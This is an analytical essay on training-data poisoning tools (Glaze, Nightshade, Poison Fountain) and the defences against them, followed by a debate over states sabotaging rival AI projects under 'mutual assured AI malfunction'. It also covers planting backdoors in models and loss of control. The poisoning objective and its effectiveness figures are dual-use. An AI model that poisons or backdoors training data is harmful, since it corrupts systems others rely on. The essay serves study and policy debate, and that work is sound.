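
Artists worry more about image generators, which can imitate a style after training on a few examples. A team at the University of Chicago built two tools against this. Both change a picture x slightly so that a model's image encoder, F, mistakes it for something else. Leaving out details, they choose the change δ that minimises

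distance(F(x + δ), F(z))

while keeping x + δ close to x for a human viewer. In Glaze, z is the same artwork in a different style, so a model that trains on the altered version learns the wrong style. In Nightshade, z shows a different object. A model may then learn to draw cats when somebody asks for dogs. Glaze is a shield for one artist's style, while Nightshade is poison in the full sense, because it aims to change what the model does for everyone.

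Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) reported that their tool, Glaze, disrupted imitation in over 92% of cases under normal conditions and over 85% against countermeasures they tried themselves. They tested it mainly on Stable Diffusion, an openly released generator, and had artists judge the results.

Nightshade needs few altered images because a generator trains on relatively few examples of any one subject. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that fewer than 100 were enough to corrupt one prompt in Stable Diffusion XL, and that the public downloaded the tool 250,000 times within five days of its release. Nightshade's developers poisoned their own copy of Stable Diffusion XL, not the company's. The downloads show demand for the tool but not whether it changed anyone's product.

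Both tools face the difficulty that Anthropic describes for attackers, because the artist publishes first and the developer responds later. *Anti-AI in the Wild* cites studies in which the protections weakened when trainers adapted to them or just enlarged the pictures. In *LightShed* (2025), Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues trained a network on pairs of clean and altered pictures until it could recognise the added pattern and subtract it. The network identified pictures treated with Nightshade with 99.98% accuracy and removed the protection well enough for the pictures to be used in training. It also worked against some tools it had not been trained on.

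LightShed's developers presented their work as a warning to artists and a reason to build better tools. A future version of Glaze might defeat LightShed, but it can't protect pictures that somebody has already copied. Glaze may still deter a company that doesn't clean its data, though *LightShed* suggests that cleaning it would not be very difficult.

### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, which appeared in January 2026, openly aims to sabotage AI training. It supplies websites with text and code that look normal but contain deliberate errors, which the sites can then serve to AI companies' crawlers (programs that copy web pages). The Register reported at the time that the 250-document study had inspired the project.

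That study does not support it, because Poison Fountain produces many different errors with no common trigger. It is meant to cause general damage, which depends on the share of the training data that is poisoned. Noticeably affecting a large model might take millions of documents, and a developer can respond by collecting more clean text.

*Anti-AI in the Wild* followed the output of Poison Fountain and two "tarpits", tools that trap crawlers in endless generated pages. The researchers found fabricated facts, misused functions or broken logic in 66.5% of the code samples from Poison Fountain. A public pipeline for selecting training code accepted 93.6% of the samples, compared with 95.0% of real code. The pipeline checks a program's form, not whether it works as described. Running tests on the code would catch some of the errors, but it takes more resources and isn't possible for most text.

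Some output had already reached public collections. The team found 564 different documents from three known sources in Common Crawl and one tarpit page in FineWeb, an openly released training dataset. Other sources may have contributed more, but a single edition of Common Crawl contains over two billion pages, so 564 documents would be less than 0.00003% of it. The researchers did not test whether the output harms a model.

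| Method | What tests showed | Tested on | Effect on a company's deployed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlearnable examples | Altered pictures teach almost nothing | Small image classifiers | None shown |
| Glaze | Disrupts imitation of a style | Stable Diffusion and similar models | None shown |
| Nightshade | Corrupts individual prompts | Open image generators | None shown |
| Poison Fountain | Output passes filters and reaches web archives | No model | None shown |

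Nobody has publicly demonstrated such an effect, but one may have occurred, since a company would have little reason to announce it.

### The case for and against

Supporters see altered data as one of the few ways for an artist or a small website to resist a large company. Lawsuits are slow and expensive, and a crawler can ignore a request to stay away. Nightshade's developers say they want to make training on unlicensed pictures so expensive that companies would rather pay for licenses. Even if a company can defeat such a tool, it has to spend money on cleaning its data. This argument is strongest when the work's owner has refused permission and the alteration harms only those who ignore the refusal.

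The argument is weaker for false text that anybody might read or reuse. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns that the damage may reach hospitals, banks and public agencies, whose models often rely on narrower datasets and weaker checks. Universities and small developers also use Common Crawl and usually can't filter it as thoroughly as large companies, so the companies the protest targets may suffer least. Faulty code could also end up in programs whose users never agreed to take part in the dispute.

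The law on these tools is unclear, and no court seems to have ruled on them. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act prohibits knowingly transmitting information or code to damage a computer without authorisation, and its definition of damage includes impairing the integrity of data. A developer could argue that poisoned material impairs the integrity of its training data. The owner of the material could answer that the developer's own crawler copied it. An artist who uses Glaze to protect a style would probably have a better defence than someone who publishes poisoned material to break other people's systems.

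Under the European Union's 2019 copyright directive, owners can take the less drastic step of reserving the right to copy their works for data mining. Without a reservation, companies may copy publicly available works for this purpose. For works online, the reservation must be machine-readable. A reservation strengthens an owner's complaint against a company that ignores it, but the directive does not expressly allow the owner to poison the company's training data.

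Few opponents of AI poison training data. In the online communities that *Anti-AI in the Wild* studied, only 4.6% of the actions people discussed or reported involved data poisoning, while disguising images was much more common. Blocking crawlers is also popular. By July 2025, more than a million customers of Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for websites, had chosen to block AI crawlers. Blocking withholds data without putting false information where others may rely on it, but some crawlers get through, and it can't remove what a company has already copied.

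## Threats of sabotage between states

A rival government might be able to delay a large AI project, which protesters can hardly do by publishing bad data. Some researchers think the threat of such sabotage could keep any country from rushing ahead. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) named this idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang headed the data company Scale AI at the time.

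### The argument and its steps

The argument concerns superintelligence, AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. If only one state had it, that state might develop weapons fast enough to overpower every other country, even nuclear powers. It might also lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Rivals would fear both outcomes and sabotage the project before it got that far. If every government expects this, none can gain by trying for a decisive lead, and all have a reason to hold back and accept inspections.

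The pressure would rise in steps:

1. Espionage, to learn how far the project has come.
2. Covert sabotage that slows or spoils the work.
3. Open cyberattacks.
4. Physical strikes on AI facilities.
5. Wider hostilities that threaten things unrelated to AI.

Each step gives the other side a chance to back down before the next. Hendrycks and colleagues deny that they advocate attacks. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney's December 2025 review of the debate, separates their claim that states will behave this way from their claim that governments should try to make the resulting standoff more stable. One can accept the first claim and reject the second.

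MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could still retaliate after being attacked. Under MAIM, the threatened state acts first. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that this reverses nuclear logic, since peace depended on neither side being able to gain from a first strike. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM never depended on retaliation and shouldn't be judged by that standard. This reply is reasonable, but if the two systems work differently, decades without nuclear war are poor evidence that MAIM would be stable.

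### Seeing a rival's progress

A government can't respond to a dangerous project it doesn't know about. Hendrycks and Khoja think spying on AI companies is fairly easy because security at most of them is lax. But Jason Ross Arnold argues in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's supporters admit.

Large data centres are easy to find, but an observer can't tell from their size what the models trained in them can do. David Abecassis points out in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) that developers can't reliably predict the abilities of their next model. Post-training and new tools can also improve a model after its developers have tested it. A spy with access to every internal document would therefore share the developers' uncertainty.

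Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues expect the threat of sabotage to give states the leverage to demand them. Abecassis considers this circular, because states would threaten to sabotage a rival that crosses a certain line, but without inspections nobody can tell whether a rival has crossed it. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. That is true, but a developer that expects sabotage also has a stronger reason to hide its work.

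Barnett and Scher (2025) note in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that the arrangement also needs security strong enough to keep models from terrorists and other non-state groups, yet weak enough for governments to watch and sabotage each other. Delaney therefore suggests that supporters of MAIM should not want companies to reach SL5, RAND's highest security level. But any other attacker as skilled as a government could exploit the same weaknesses.

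### Where to draw the line

The main red line that MAIM's supporters propose is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research entirely on their own and each generation builds the next. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections it would take months or years to reach superintelligence. Abecassis thinks it could go too fast for a rival to notice and respond. A rival that needs two months to detect the recursion and one more to decide what to do would have nine months left to act if the recursion took a year. If it took six weeks, it would be over before the rival detected it. Nobody has observed a full recursion, so both sides rely on forecasts.

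The line that would trigger sabotage is also blurred, because AI systems take over research gradually. A developer can always go slightly further without giving its rival an obvious moment to act, a tactic strategists call salami slicing. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, lists this as one of several differences from nuclear deterrence, where a missile launch is unmistakable.

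Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a vague line can still deter. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has used a cyberattack to take down the US power grid. The comparison is imperfect because a state has to do something exceptional to attack a power grid, while a developer could cross the AI line by continuing its ordinary work for another month.

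Abecassis would set the limit much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Outsiders can monitor these more easily, but such a limit would also delay useful AI.

### How much delay sabotage causes

Delaney counts an attack campaign as effective only if it delays AI development by at least six months. Most ways of spoiling a single run fall well short of that. Suppose a saboteur damages a 100-day run on day 60, and the developer needs five days to diagnose the problem and restart:

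| Damage | What survives | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption noticed on day 63 | Clean checkpoint from day 60 | 8 days |
| Corruption noticed on day 100 | Clean checkpoint from day 60 | 45 days |
| Corruption noticed on day 100 | No clean checkpoint | 105 days |
| Loss of 11% of the chips | Checkpoint and the other chips | About 10 days |
| Loss of the whole site | Checkpoint stored elsewhere | The wait for other chips |
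| Loss of the whole site | No checkpoint | The wait, plus 60 days |

If each successful attack caused eight days' delay, a saboteur would need 23 of them to cause six months' delay, and each one would make the developer more careful. Even losing the entire run causes a delay of only 105 days. A saboteur who remained undetected could spoil the repeated run too, so finding the cause may matter more than recovering the weights. ByteDance said that an intern's interference there lasted about two months.

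Destroyed hardware takes longer to replace. *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Hindustan Times, puts the cost of AI capacity at $50 billion or more per gigawatt. A site for 100,000 GPUs might need about 100 MW, so replacing it would cost at least $5 billion, and the developer would have to wait for chips and electrical equipment. Hendrycks and Khoja say powerful states could also block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. But a company with spare capacity elsewhere could move the training run there within days, perhaps by serving fewer customers.

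Doubt about a model could delay a state more than lost training would. Delaney suggests that a state could plant a backdoor in a rival's model, or claim to have done so. Since testing can't rule out a well-hidden backdoor, the rival government might hesitate to use the model for military purposes. Signed checkpoints wouldn't remove the doubt, because the backdoor could have come from the training data.

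### The comparison with Stuxnet

Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges in Iran's uranium enrichment programme. Experts widely attribute it to the United States and Israel. Hendrycks and colleagues use it as a precedent for covert sabotage of AI. Stuxnet shows that a state can use software to physically damage another state's strategic programme without starting a war.

Stuxnet is weaker evidence that sabotage can stop a programme. Abecassis says that it probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Iran continued its nuclear programme, and Hendrycks and Khoja themselves described American efforts to stop it as "ongoing" in September 2025.

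AI hardware differs from centrifuges in ways that could make sabotage easier or harder. One failed chip can stall a whole training run, while a broken centrifuge leaves the others working. However, the run can restart from a checkpoint. If a run with 40 days left lost 11% of its chips, it would need about 45 days to finish. Abecassis adds that AI chips vary in design and belong to different organisations, and that operators who noticed an attack could limit it by switching off the power.

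The political comparison is also limited. Iran had no nuclear weapons, so its restraint is weak evidence of how the United States or China would respond to an attack by the other.

### When no single run matters

Sabotaging a training run works best when a country's progress depends on that run. Barnett and Scher think the potential for sabotage is probably high today because frontier training needs many thousands of advanced chips, but they warn that this could change. Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge from many small steps, unevenly across fields.

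Some of those steps are short and separate. If sabotage had spoiled one of the five specialist models behind *K2-Horizon*, the team could have retrained it and kept the other four. If a country has 20 equally useful projects and sabotage halves the speed of one, the country's total progress falls by 2.5%.

An intelligence recursion would be hard to spoil for a similar reason. Much of the work would be running models that write code and design experiments. Their results are ordinary files that a company can copy, so an attack would mainly stop the work while the chips were unavailable.

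Chips that serve many projects can still sit in one building, and destroying it would affect all of those projects. Wildeford and Delaney note that developers could respond by spreading training over many sites or moving it underground. These changes take time and money. Hendrycks and Khoja count such costs as a success for deterrence, because money spent on protection isn't available for research.

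Security measures are likely to defeat the milder forms of sabotage first. The philosophers Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) warn in *Against racing to AGI* that if AI projects become resistant to cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles remains, which they consider dangerously unstable. They are open to carefully designed deterrence but prefer cooperation.

### Iran's strikes on data centres

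No confirmed case of one state sabotaging another's AI training had become public by early December 2026. The closest precedent is Iran's attack on Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began striking Iran, drones directly hit two AWS sites in the United Arab Emirates. Another strike landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it, according to AWS's statement in Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that the Uptime Institute, which advises data centre operators, called it the first confirmed military attack on a cloud provider of this size.

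Amazon divides each region into separate zones so that its services can survive the loss of one. The drones put two of the three zones in the Emirates out of action. Fires and the water used to put them out added to the damage. Some customers lost data permanently, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026). A developer that kept all its checkpoints in one region like this could have lost them too, so at least one copy should be stored far away.

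More than six months after the attack, a site in Abu Dhabi and one in Bahrain were still mostly offline, according to the Hindustan Times report. Iran also claimed in July to have destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles (TechSpot, *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain*, 2026). If that is true, the second attack may explain part of the Bahrain outage, so the Abu Dhabi site is better evidence of how long repairs take.

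The strikes show that a state at war will attack commercial data centres and that drones can disable one for longer than Delaney's six months. They don't show that such attacks would delay AI development, because the targets were cloud sites smaller than the largest AI data centres, and AWS told customers to move their work to other regions. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they chose the Bahrain site because it handled work for the US military, not for any AI training there.

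The strikes also did not test whether sabotage leads to war, because the war had already begun. They are consistent with Karl Mueller of RAND's point in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that AI facilities may become targets in conflicts unrelated to AI.

Fear of another attack may also slow construction. The Emirates plan a 5-gigawatt data centre complex, and OpenAI was to take a fifth of it but had not signed a lease by September. The same report says Emirati officials have considered underground buildings and drone defences, which would add considerable cost.

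### Whether the threat would deter anyone

Deterrence can work by denial, which makes an action likely to fail, or by punishment, which threatens harm to the actor even if the action succeeds. MAIM relies mainly on denial. Mazarr recalls an earlier RAND critique in which he, Mueller and Iskander Rehman argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. A state that reached superintelligence before the attack might also be able to prevent it.

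The critique contains a further problem, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A state that stops its own AI project loses about as much as one whose project a rival destroys, so it may as well try. A simple calculation shows what this implies. Let V be the value of winning the race, s the chance that sabotage prevents it, and C the extra cost of trying and failing compared with not trying. Racing is worthwhile on average if

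(1 − s)·V > s·C

which means that s has to be below V/(V + C). If V is 100 and C is 5, mostly wasted investment, sabotage must succeed more than 95% of the time to deter. If failure also brings punishment that raises C to 100, a success rate above 50% is enough. A cautious government might give up at lower odds, as Abecassis notes, while one that expects its rival to win if it holds back would accept higher ones.

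Reports of simulated crises give some reason to doubt that sabotage would reach such rates. In two series that Abecassis describes, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects. The sabotage slowed progress, but he had not seen it stop progress. These results are weak evidence because the players' assumptions determine them.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat of sabotage is useful even against a state determined to race, because that state may choose less risky methods and will reveal its intentions if it refuses inspections. This is more plausible than the claim that no state would dare to race, but even if they are right, the threat would only make the race slower and perhaps more careful.

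Delaney has put numbers on the main steps. He uses the example of a Chinese threat to an American project:

| Claim | Delaney's probability |
|---|---|
| China expects American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless | About 70% |
| If so, China attacks and causes at least six months' delay | About 60% |
| If so, the United States backs down | About 60% |

Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives about 25% for the whole chain. These probabilities are personal estimates. Raising each by ten percentage points would give 39%, and lowering each by ten would give 15%.

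### The danger of war

A threat strong enough to stop a project may also provoke retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney point out that a 2018 US nuclear policy review left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike would be even more dangerous. In the RAND critique, Mazarr and his colleagues fear a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in which both governments watch each other anxiously and may attack over a misunderstanding.

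Hendrycks and Khoja attribute the danger of war to the race to superintelligence and propose containing it with MAIM, through known steps of escalation, regular talks and inspections. Barnett and Scher's ratings partly support this argument. They rate the risk of war as high both under mutual threats of sabotage and in an American race for dominance, but the risk of losing control of AI as lower under the threats. If governments mostly leave AI companies alone, as they do now, they rate the risk of war as only medium. MAIM may therefore be an improvement on an all-out national race but not on the present situation.

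The danger depends partly on what leaders believe. James Fearon, a political scientist and another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, argues that even very advanced AI would not let a state safely invade a nuclear power. If governments accepted this, they would have less reason to attack a rival's project. Mueller warns that a false belief that a decisive advantage is imminent could have the same effect as a real advantage.

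Covert sabotage adds another risk of misunderstanding. Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't require anyone to know who carried out an attack, since the prospect of failure is itself a deterrent. They also say that early, limited attacks can signal that a developer has crossed a line, but sabotage that looks like an ordinary fault can't serve that purpose. A government that expects sabotage could also mistake accidental failures, which are common in large training runs, for an attack.

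### Making attacks less useful

Several critics would rather protect AI projects than keep them vulnerable. Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. Because neither would trust the promise alone, he also wants the United States to disperse and defend its facilities, watch foreign progress closely and avoid falling far behind. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, likewise favour a resilient AI industry and defences against whatever military uses of AI appear, rather than trying to win the AI race or slow it.

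Protection also has drawbacks. Mueller notes that a state has to pay for most of it in advance, and that an attacker can attack whatever remains unprotected. Protection also does nothing about a developer losing control of its own system, one of the dangers MAIM is meant to prevent. Barnett and Scher would address that danger through an international agreement to build the means to halt AI development, which could include agreed shut-off mechanisms in chips.

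These proposals conflict. Delaney suggests that supporters of MAIM should want data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, while those who want the United States to win the race should favour hardened sites and distributed training. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a rival could see hardening as a drastic escalation. A government that protects its data centres only to survive an attack would therefore need to convince its rivals that it isn't preparing to race.
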